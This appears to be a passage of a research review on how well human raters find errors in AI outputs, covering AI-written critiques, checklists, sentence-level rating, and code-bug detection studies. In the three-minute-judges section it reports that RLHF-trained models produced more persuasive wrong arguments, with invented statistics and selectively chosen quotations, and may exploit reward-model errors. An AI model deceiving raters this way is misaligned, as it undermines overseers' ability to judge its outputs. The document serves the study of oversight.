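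Checking every sentence doesn't guarantee that raters will make the necessary comparison either. One summary in Subbiah and colleagues' collection describes a narrator who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but the end of the story reveals that he is luring a woman to his home to kill her and eat her heart. The workers who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed the error, though it is obvious once someone points it out. A checklist question about the whole response, such as Hosking and colleagues' item on self-contradiction, at least prompts raters to compare distant passages, but it doesn't help them decide which ones.

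## The case for showing raters AI-written critiques

Some errors, like the one in the Valentine's Day summary, are obvious once someone points them out. Supporters of AI-written critiques want a model to point out possible errors and the rater to check each one and keep those that are real.

The argument is that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it, that models find flaws people miss, and that people can reject a model's wrong suggestions. Critiques help only if all three are true. A model that finds only what the rater would have found anyway adds little, and a rater who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms.

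### Is checking easier than finding?

A rater looking for errors in the bleach reply has to consider every claim in it and can't tell when they have found them all. If the rater is shown the critique "Berthollet did this in 1785, not 1885", they have only one date to look up. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compare this to the many problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

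The comparison is limited because checking a model's criticisms can confirm the flaws it mentions but can't show that the answer has no others. Some criticisms also take a long time to check. To confirm that a long report never mentions a side effect, someone has to read the whole report. Saunders and colleagues concede that some tasks may not break down into easier checks. Judging a plan to solve climate change could raise economic questions that are just as hard, and answering those could require predictions about the climate.

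*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 32 graduates answering multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered from scratch, some first read two other people's solutions, and some also read two critiques of those solutions. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66% from scratch, 83% with the solutions, and 91% with the critiques as well. The time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

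That support is weaker than it looks because people who read critiques also benefit from the work that went into them. The researchers therefore compared these readers with a majority vote among people who had read only the solutions, keeping the total effort equal. Across five kinds of question, the advantage of reading critiques shrank to between 0 and 4 percentage points.

AI-written critiques also added little in this experiment. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right, and seeing two solutions from an AI model raised that to 69%. Adding two AI critiques of those solutions raised it only to 70%, one more correct answer out of 64. With a smaller model, critiques added two correct answers in mathematics and five in English. The critiques didn't consistently save time either.

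Some developers already rely on checking errors being easier than finding them. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments about AI agents' mistakes, people reviewed only the runs in which a model had flagged at least one error, because searching the others would have been more work. But if the model misses every error in a run, no person reviews that run.

### What models find and miss

People miss errors, which leaves some for a model to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper.

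*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI models find different problems than human reviewers do. In the study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. Of the AI criticisms, 26% were unlike anything a human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged about 82% of that group correct. The best human reviewer of each paper was right more often, about 92% of the time.

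The human reviewers may have noticed some of these extra points and left them out, since the scientists rated them as highly significant somewhat less often than the points that both the models and the reviewers raised. Together, the three models raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although the researchers had limited each model to five criticisms per paper.

Planted errors give a clearer measure of what models miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors changed a statement, while others deleted information a careful reader would expect, such as how a study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93.

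The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, readers should wonder whether the researchers reported only the results they liked.

Litvak did not test human readers or measure false alarms. The missing false-alarm count is a serious gap because GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but a rater would have to check them to tell.

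The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested models on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with planted errors. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two openly available models built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors.

A model can match people on average and still be much worse at finding one type of error. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* compared the model DeepSeek-R1 with radiologists on the same reports. The model found 83% of the errors, junior radiologists 80% and senior radiologists 78%, but these differences could be due to chance. For errors where something had been added to a report, the model found only 53%, while the best radiologist found 89%. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) similarly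 found that AI reviewers of graduate students' projects caught technical errors that human reviewers often overlooked, but were worse at judging how the students interpreted their statistics.

These studies support the claim that models can find errors people miss, but they don't show whether raters do better when they see a model's criticisms. Finding that out requires an experiment on the raters.

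### OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They used topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One of their example summaries describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

The raters were contractors paid by the hour. For each summary, they wrote as many different criticisms as they could and gave an overall rating from 1 to 7. Some also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, with duplicates removed, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and then edit it.

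Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, a person wrote another honestly, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters judged each kind with or without AI critiques, and a different rater handled each of the six conditions. The source texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Raters had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to take long enough to be thorough.

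The person who had planted each flaw then checked whether raters had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid share of criticisms, flawed summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per flawed summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| AI-written summaries with a reported flaw | 54% | 78% |
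| Average rating of AI-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is the main result. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. Even with help and no time limit, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so raters were not accepting everything the model suggested, unless its suggestions were about as accurate as their own criticisms. But because raters made more criticisms at about the same precision, they also made more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.39 per flawed summary with help, compared with 0.23 without.

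The results for AI-written summaries are harder to interpret because nobody knew how many flaws the summaries had. The critiques led raters to report more problems and give lower ratings. Minor criticisms increased the most, and Saunders and colleagues describe some of them as nit-picking, but major and critical ones increased too.

Most of the model's critiques were about missing information, a kind of error that no system caught in some of Litvak's cases. But the tasks were very different. The summarization model could compare each summary with the full text, while Litvak's systems were given only the altered papers and had to infer what was missing.

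### What the experiment compared

Both groups had to write down every flaw they could find, so the experiment measured the effect of AI help on people who were already writing critiques. It doesn't show whether raters who write critiques catch more errors than raters who only give a score. The 27% is the detection rate for critiques written without AI help, and there is no matching figure for raters who only give a score.

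AI help also made criticisms easier to report. A rater who noticed a small fault but would not have bothered to describe it could add it with one click, and raters edited only 15% of the critiques they used. This may explain some of the increase in minor criticisms. It is less likely to explain the result for the hidden flaws, which their authors had tried to make severe.

The model had learned to write critiques from examples by the same pool of contractors, so its suggestions may have helped partly by reminding raters what other contractors would look for. Similarly, in the study by Riley and colleagues, a second pass by another translator added marks.

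### Minutes and number of suggestions

Raters who saw AI critiques took slightly longer overall, but only because they reported more flaws. Each additional criticism went with about one more minute of work. In an earlier pilot, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques they showed. The last column below is minutes divided by criticisms.

| AI critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Criticisms per summary | Minutes per criticism |
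|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

The time differences could easily be due to chance, but the increase in criticisms is clear. The first four suggestions added 0.32 criticisms per summary and the next four added 0.25, so raters still benefited from a longer list. The pilot figures don't separate valid criticisms from invalid ones.

The researchers also tried having the model support each critique with quotations that raters could click to find in the text. This saved a little under a minute but didn't lead raters to report more flaws. Highlighting phrases that appeared in both the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

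### Choosing between two answers

Before asking raters to list flaws, the team tried to help them choose the better of two answers, a task closer to what standard RLHF needs. The team treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single rater's judgment closer to it.

Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. Raters chose faster with help, but measuring any effect on accuracy required so much more labour that the team abandoned the task.

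The standard of correctness may have hidden some of the benefit. If all five unaided people overlooked an error, an assisted rater who caught it and chose the other answer would have counted as wrong. But human-written critiques showed a benefit under the same standard, so the simplest explanation is that the model's critiques weren't good enough. In a separate comparison, raters found the model's critiques helpful much less often than those written by people.

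This weakens the case for using critiques in RLHF. Raters who list more flaws may still prefer the same answer, especially if most of the new flaws are minor or both answers contain them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked with the team, thought the study was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting. But he thought the help was slight and the study did not yet show convincingly that the approach would work in practice. He thought the most direct test would be whether critiques made people faster and more accurate at judging ordinary AI summaries, with careful readers of the full text deciding who was right. The effects were too small to measure this without an enormous amount of human work, so he gave more weight to the results on hidden flaws. He found the comparison of time spent less satisfying.

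OpenAI was more optimistic in its announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), noting that the models helped people even though they were no better than people at the task. It also acknowledged that summaries are fairly easy to judge, taking people about ten minutes, and that the real test would be harder tasks.

More capable models should write better critiques, and Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers. But the models were better at recognising a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't narrow as they got larger. A model's critique may therefore leave out problems that the model can detect.

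### Help with court judgments

More recent trials have tested other kinds of AI help on tasks with clearer right answers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company collecting it can ask to win by default. Court staff must then check, in about four minutes per case, that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements.

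The researchers trained 66 law students to do these checks and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show defects caught and false alarms separately for the five requirements that some cases failed. Each group completed 204 case reviews.

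| Requirement | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with AI | False alarms alone | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is documented and recent enough | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address is documented | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request doesn't exceed the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed is documented | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Ownership of the debt is documented | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
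| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

The detection rate rose from 75% to 84%, but six of the eight extra catches concerned a single requirement. False alarms fell by almost half, which accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The time limit may also have favoured the assisted group. The software recorded any unfinished check as "satisfied", so slower students who ran out of time could miss defects.

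The assistant gave a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" on each part of every requirement, with an explanation and quotations from the case files. A student who couldn't find proof of the last payment might wrongly reject the case, but the assistant could point to the page with the proof. A critique that lists possible faults doesn't show which requirements are met, so it might not reduce false alarms in the same way.

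Both groups also worked through the same checklist, so the study doesn't test the checklist's effect. The unaided students rejected more defective cases than the court had, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that the checklist and the extra time may have helped them. The assistant alone was nearly as accurate as the students who used it. The students were 1 to 3 points more accurate on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

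### When suggestions are wrong

The law students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but experts in another study missed more than half of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the judgments wrong. They rejected 44% of the wrong judgments and 10% of the correct ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

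How the help is presented also matters. In the Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers. The researchers focused on sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker judged only 60% of these correctly, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time.

Different groups then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, which made the help more like a critique, were not significantly more accurate than raters working alone, partly because they tended to follow the verdict when it was wrong.

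Even the quotations stopped helping as raters gained experience. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A benefit measured on beginners may therefore not last in a permanent team.

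None of these trials compared AI critiques with giving people more time for a second pass, which also finds many missed errors. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot that would make this comparison. Fifty students will complete a review on their own, then either receive AI feedback or keep working unaided for the same amount of time. The researchers will measure whether the feedback helps students find more major problems without raising more false ones.

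## Whether specific questions find more factual and logical errors

Of the alternatives to an overall judgment, an error checklist changes the task least, because the rater doesn't have to locate or explain anything. If a direct question is enough to make people look for errors, raters should catch more of them with a checklist than with an overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues collected the most useful data on this.

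### What overall scores leave out

Their first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. Crowd workers in the scoring group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while a separate group answered the checklist questions. Four workers from each group judged every text. The researchers averaged the scores and took the most common answer to each question.

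In the regression that gave factual errors so little weight, six of the ten error types lowered the overall score. The other four, which included harmful content and bad grammar, appeared in fewer than 1% of texts. The regression method gives no weight to factors that explain little of the variation in scores, so the lack of weight for harmful content doesn't mean that raters tolerate it.

The scoring group may have overlooked factual errors or not minded them, but the checklist answers may also be inaccurate. As an attention check, the researchers included some texts written for a different request than the one shown. Workers rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. These texts should fail on relevance, but they are no more likely than others to contain false statements, and the researchers told workers to judge facts regardless of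 the request. The checklist group still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then answer each question to match it. If so, raters sometimes report a factual error only because they disliked the text. Such false alarms would also make factual errors look less important in the regression than they are.

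### How many errors the checklist missed

The second experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors checklist raters catch. The researchers generated 1,500 new texts, giving the models hidden instructions to make some sound authoritative and persuasive and others cautious and unsure. The rest had no tone instruction. Crowd workers filled in the checklist, and the researchers labelled 300 of the texts themselves. The figures below leave out texts where the model refused the request.

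| Error and tone | Raters reported | Researchers found | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, no instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Factual, authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Factual, cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Misstates request, no instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Misstates request, authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Misstates request, cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |

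The last column is the second column divided by the third. Out of 1,000 texts written without an instruction, about 203 would contain a factual error, and raters would report errors in 43 texts. Raters would therefore catch at most 21% of the faulty texts, and fewer if any of those reports were false alarms.

These ceilings are rough estimates. The researchers' percentages match 12 faulty texts out of 59 with no instruction and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative tone. With so few texts, chance alone could put the first ceiling from about 13% to 36% and the second from about 6% to 14%. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they labelled the texts, and may have counted small slips that an ordinary reader would let pass.

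Combining several raters' answers probably hid some errors that individuals had noticed. Suppose four people check each text, as in the first experiment, and each independently spots 30% of the errors. Taking the most common answer and counting ties as half would give a detection rate of about 22%, close to the ceiling in the table. Yet 76% of the errors would be spotted by at least one of the four. In practice that share would be somewhat lower, because real errors differ in difficulty.

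The raters marked no passages, so nobody can check whether a "yes" referred to the same false statement that the researchers had found. The detection rate for overall scores on these texts is also unknown, so raters may have caught two or three times as many errors with the checklist as they would have with an overall score, or no more.

### Confident answers

The effect of tone is more convincing than the exact percentages. Raters reported about three times as many factual errors in the cautious texts as in the authoritative ones, although the cautious texts had about half as many by the researchers' count. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors but not why raters reported more. People are apparently more suspicious of hedged claims than of confident ones. Raters reported factual errors about equally often in texts with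 simple and complicated language.

The checklist results show that an assertive tone influences raters even when the question is only about facts and the instructions tell them to look the facts up. A checklist therefore may not protect against answers that are confident but wrong, and overall scores don't either. A third group of workers rated how assertive each text was, and those ratings correlated strongly with the overall scores (0.68). The correlation doesn't prove that tone raises scores, because good answers may sound more assertive.

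Training on such judgments could reward an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

### Scores given after a checklist

Raters who filled in the checklist also gave an overall score at the end. For almost every error type, these scores correlated more strongly with the reported errors than did the scores of raters who had never seen the checklist. Hosking and colleagues describe this as priming, in which raters who have just looked for certain errors give them more weight.

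Part of the difference would appear even without priming. When the same person reports the errors and gives the score, a mistaken belief that a date is wrong affects both, rather than only one as it would if different people did the two tasks.

Average scores avoid that problem, and they differed little between the two groups. Across the four models and the human-written texts, the checklist group's averages were between 0.13 points lower and 0.03 points higher than the scoring group's on the five-point scale. The groups still ranked different models first. The scoring group put Falcon 40B just ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the checklist group put MPT 30B ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. The checklist group had reported eight of the ten error types more often for Falcon, but factual errors more often for MPT. So the checklist may have made people take more account of the faults they saw,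 but factual errors don't explain the change in ranking, and gaps this small could be chance.

### The same planted errors under two questions

*Style Over Substance* comes closer to a direct comparison, because people judged the same planted errors under a general question and a specific one. GPT-4 answered 40 everyday questions, with deliberate factual errors in some of the answers, and the researchers checked and edited the answers by hand. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

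People compared two answers and said which was better overall, or called it a tie. In another round, they made separate choices for accuracy, helpfulness and language. The study turned these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The table shows how often the ratings predict that a short correct answer will beat a short answer with several major errors, counting a tie as half a win.

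| Judges | Overall question | Accuracy question |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% | 51% |
| Better-educated judges | 76% | 81% |

A result of 50% would mean no preference. Asking crowd workers specifically about accuracy did not help them catch errors, even ones this serious. The other judges, who all held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, did slightly better with the accuracy question on short answers and slightly worse on longer ones, where their result fell from 83% to 78%. They made only 200 of the overall comparisons, so neither change is strong evidence. Results differed far more between the two groups of judges than between the two questions.

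These are preferences, not detection rates, so some people may have noticed an error and still preferred the flawed answer overall. This is less likely for the accuracy question, where people who noticed the error should have chosen the other answer.

### One sentence at a time

A developer can also ask raters about a small piece of text instead of a type of error. Bologna and colleagues tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to 100 patients' questions from a health app. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences. They saw some answers as wholes first and others as sentences first. Because the same physicians judged the same answers in both formats, any difference between the formats can't be due to one having better raters.

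| What physicians judged | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences | Agreement after combining sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Explains risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

For the last column, the researchers combined each physician's sentence ratings into one verdict on the answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. The researchers sensibly explain the pattern by saying that a physician can often check a medical fact within one sentence but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant. One physician found the highlighted sentences tricky for this reason.

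The rise in agreement from 0.74 to 0.90 does not show that physicians caught more errors, since raters can agree without detecting errors. The statistic used here, Randolph's kappa, can also be very high when errors are rare. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if people guessed and chose each rating equally often, which is unrealistic when nearly all the answers are correct.

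If each physician called 3% of the answers incorrect at random, without reading them, any two would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would approve nearly everything. This kappa treats 50% agreement as chance because there are two possible verdicts, so it would be (0.94 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.88, the same as for the combined sentence ratings. The physicians certainly weren't picking at random, but we can't tell from this kappa how many errors they found.

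The physicians who rated the answers seem to have reported fewer problems when they judged single sentences than when they judged whole answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness of the physician-written answers rose from 0.78 for whole answers to 0.99 for sentences. GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues think that raters marked whole physician-written answers down for being brief, and that rating sentences removed this bias. They may well be right, but the raters may also have noticed problems in whole answers that no single sentence contained. The researchers acknowledge that sentence ratings can miss errors that span sentences, such as errors about dosages. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent list of the errors.

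When the physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, they repeated their correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result doesn't support the idea that sentence ratings are more reliable in every sense.

### Long summaries

*LongEval*, which inspired the medical study, found a similar gain in agreement on summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Some raters gave each summary a single score for faithfulness to the source. Others accepted or rejected each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted. Judging each clause reduced the typical spread between raters' scores for a story summary from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. For the biomedical summaries, the spread fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 for versions that copied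 less from the source. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

Adding up many small judgments tends to bring raters' total scores closer together, whether or not they find the same errors. For example, if three people each reject two of a summary's 20 clauses, all three score it 90%, even if no two of them rejected the same clause.

The same study included a more informative test with planted errors. The researchers changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses of human-written story summaries, then mixed these with 50 unchanged clauses. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Even if all their mistakes were missed errors, they caught 86% of the planted errors, far more than the checklist raters in Hosking's experiment could have caught.

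The task was much easier, though, because raters judged one clause at a time, half of the clauses were wrong, and the raters had the story in front of them. The researchers were testing whether highlighting relevant parts of the story would help (it didn't), so no group judged the altered summaries as wholes. The 86% shows that people can recognise this kind of error when a form directs them to the right clause, but not how many errors they would have missed otherwise.

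Natural errors are harder to catch. Of the 60 faulty story summaries that Subbiah and colleagues identified, 20 had errors so obvious that every method caught them. Of the other 40, the workers who judged each sentence caught 15 and the researchers caught 23. The difficult errors were often in small details. In one summary, the same man rejects and insults a woman, but in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

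In a third method, which used the most specific questions, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and new workers said whether they agreed with each one before judging the summary. They caught 30 of the 40 difficult cases but also rejected 15 of the 36 sound summaries. Workers found the most errors in this collection when asked about named details, but this method relies on a model to choose the details, and a plausible false suggestion can persuade the rater.

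### Finding the wrong step in an argument

The studies described here give no direct evidence that people catch more logical errors when asked to find the faulty step. None of them ran a fair test, which would give the same flawed solutions to two similar groups and ask one group only whether the final answer is right and the other to find the first wrong step.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied only people who were looking for a faulty step. Their 50 participants, recruited from university classes, checked GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. The researchers planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the step with the error, say there was none, or say they couldn't tell. Each person saw the same problem laid out in six ways.

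| Layout of the solution | Found the wrong step | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Steps from the majority of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Everyone answered the same question, but the share who found the wrong step ranged from about half to nearly all. So the wording of the question only partly determines whether people find a logical error. How the model presents its reasoning may matter as much.

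The ranking is shaky. Each row is based on at most 50 judgments, split between the two columns, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% false alarms may be due to about three people. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the layouts, so the layouts weren't tested identically. Participants who see the same problem six times can compare the versions and notice which one differs. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps. For these reasons, 95.5% is probably a poor guide to how people would do with a long, unfamiliar argument.

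Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. They liked the layout with a plan most overall, but found only 57.1% of the errors in it. They most often chose ordered subproblems as the best layout for locating errors, even though it led to the most false alarms.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary step-by-step text with interactive displays of the same kind of reasoning. People checked solutions somewhat more accurately with the interactive displays for most of the nine error types, though the difference for any single type could have been due to chance.

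*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people checking chains of reasoning had more trouble spotting a missing premise than an inconsistency or an invented claim. AI models had the same difficulty. For example, the swimming-pool argument in the bleach reply works only if household bleach is as dilute as pool water, which the reply never states. A rater who checks each sentence can accept that pools contain chlorine and that people swim in them safely, and still miss the flaw unless they ask what connects those facts to the conclusion. Asking for the first wrong step at least directs the rater to "so undiluted bleach cannot harm your skin", but the rater still has to supply the missing premise.

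### Judges with three minutes

A more specific question would most need to help raters who are short of time. In a reading task, Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument and any evidence it quoted.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to spot because, for example, they defended one answer at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, its wrong arguments were more consistent. They contained plausible but invented statistics, passages selected because they seemed to support the wrong answer, or subtle mistakes about cause and effect. Raters also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence.

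A checklist question about self-contradiction would probably have helped raters catch the original model's mistakes but few of the later ones. A question about evidence might do better, since a rater can search the passage for a quoted statistic, but that search would not reveal that a real quotation had been taken out of context.

In one version of the experiment, the reward model learned from people who had judged arguments with no time limit and instructions to do their best. Wrong answers still became more persuasive, and the share that hurried raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The language model may have been able to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which imitated the unhurried judgments imperfectly.

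Wen and colleagues did not ask raters to mark the false statement or faulty inference, and they list more detailed feedback as a question for future work. Their materials would be well suited to comparing marking errors with giving one overall judgment, but someone would first have to locate the error in each wrong argument.

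## What reviewers catch and miss in code

For decades, software engineers have compared ways of looking for errors. They can list the faults in a document or program beforehand and count how many each reviewer reports. In a software inspection, several people read the same material separately, write down every fault they notice, and then usually meet to combine their lists. Since all the reviewers describe individual faults, these experiments can't show what they would miss if they gave only an overall judgment, but they show whether guidance helps people find more faults.

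### Checklists and assigned reading tasks

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested three kinds of guidance on 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. Teams of three inspected two documents that specified what a program must do. One was for a water-level monitor (24 pages, 42 known faults) and the other for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The researchers planted none of the faults. Each person had two hours to read alone, and then the team had up to two hours to meet.

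Unguided readers received only a list of fault categories. Checklist readers also received detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, such as whether the document defined every interface clearly. In the third group, each team member had a different task with its own procedure. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams reported.

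| Guidance | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Assigned tasks | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Teams with assigned tasks found the most faults in every column, although the researchers estimated that the three tasks covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. Assigned tasks gave reviewers a procedure to follow and also kept them from duplicating one another's work, so either change could explain the difference. The results are for teams, so they don't show that a person working alone would find more with an assigned task. Each figure for the professionals comes from only two teams.

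The professionals found fewer faults than the students in every comparison. This may be because most of each specification was written in formal notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

The meetings didn't help. For every 100 known faults, the professional teams found about five new ones while meeting but left out about seven that a member had already written down. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues persuaded some reviewers that real faults weren't faults, and that other reviewers couldn't reconstruct what they had seen.

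Studies disagree about whether checklists make no difference or do harm. The students' results with checklists and with unguided reading didn't differ significantly, but the professionals did significantly worse with checklists. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), which used program code, unguided reviewers found about 43% of the defects and checklist reviewers about 35%, but the difference wasn't significant. Checklist reviewers also raised slightly more false alarms. The study cites an experiment by Lanubile and Visaggio that found no difference between the two methods. *Less is More* (2022) notes that few studies have tested checklists in modern code review, and mentions one in which they seemed to help guide students.

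A long list of general questions may do little to change how reviewers search for errors. Checklists for rating AI answers are usually shorter, but they also name types of error without explaining how to look for them.

### How OpenAI planted bugs and scored catches

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers could find bugs in its code. They compared the contractors with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained through RLHF to write critiques. They started with real requests and answers that consisted mostly of Python code, and contractors added bugs to the code.

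In one example, a function should have created several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return the same list several times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The program still runs, and its output looks right until someone changes a list.

McAleese and colleagues had a rule that an AI critic must miss each bug at least once in three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce it, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both people and models to spot. Because the rule removes bugs that the critic always catches, it should, if anything, have made the test harder for the models.

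Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined 4% of tasks. The median critique took about 50 minutes to write. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code, so these reviewers had far more time for each line than a hurried rater would.

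Contractors scored the critiques by comparing four at a time, without knowing which came from people, and nobody rated their own work. They read a description of the planted bug, then rated on the seven-point scale whether each critique had pointed it out. They agreed with each other more about this rating than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained quibbles, presumably because they knew from the description what to look for.

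ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on bugs that contractors had planted in the same way, but ChatGPT had no such training. Scorers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. The lower figure for natural bugs makes sense because a person had already caught every bug in that set.

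### Why the contractors caught fewer bugs

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results, starting with the most important:

1. The contractors made fewer comments than the models.
2. They sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were very hard to find.

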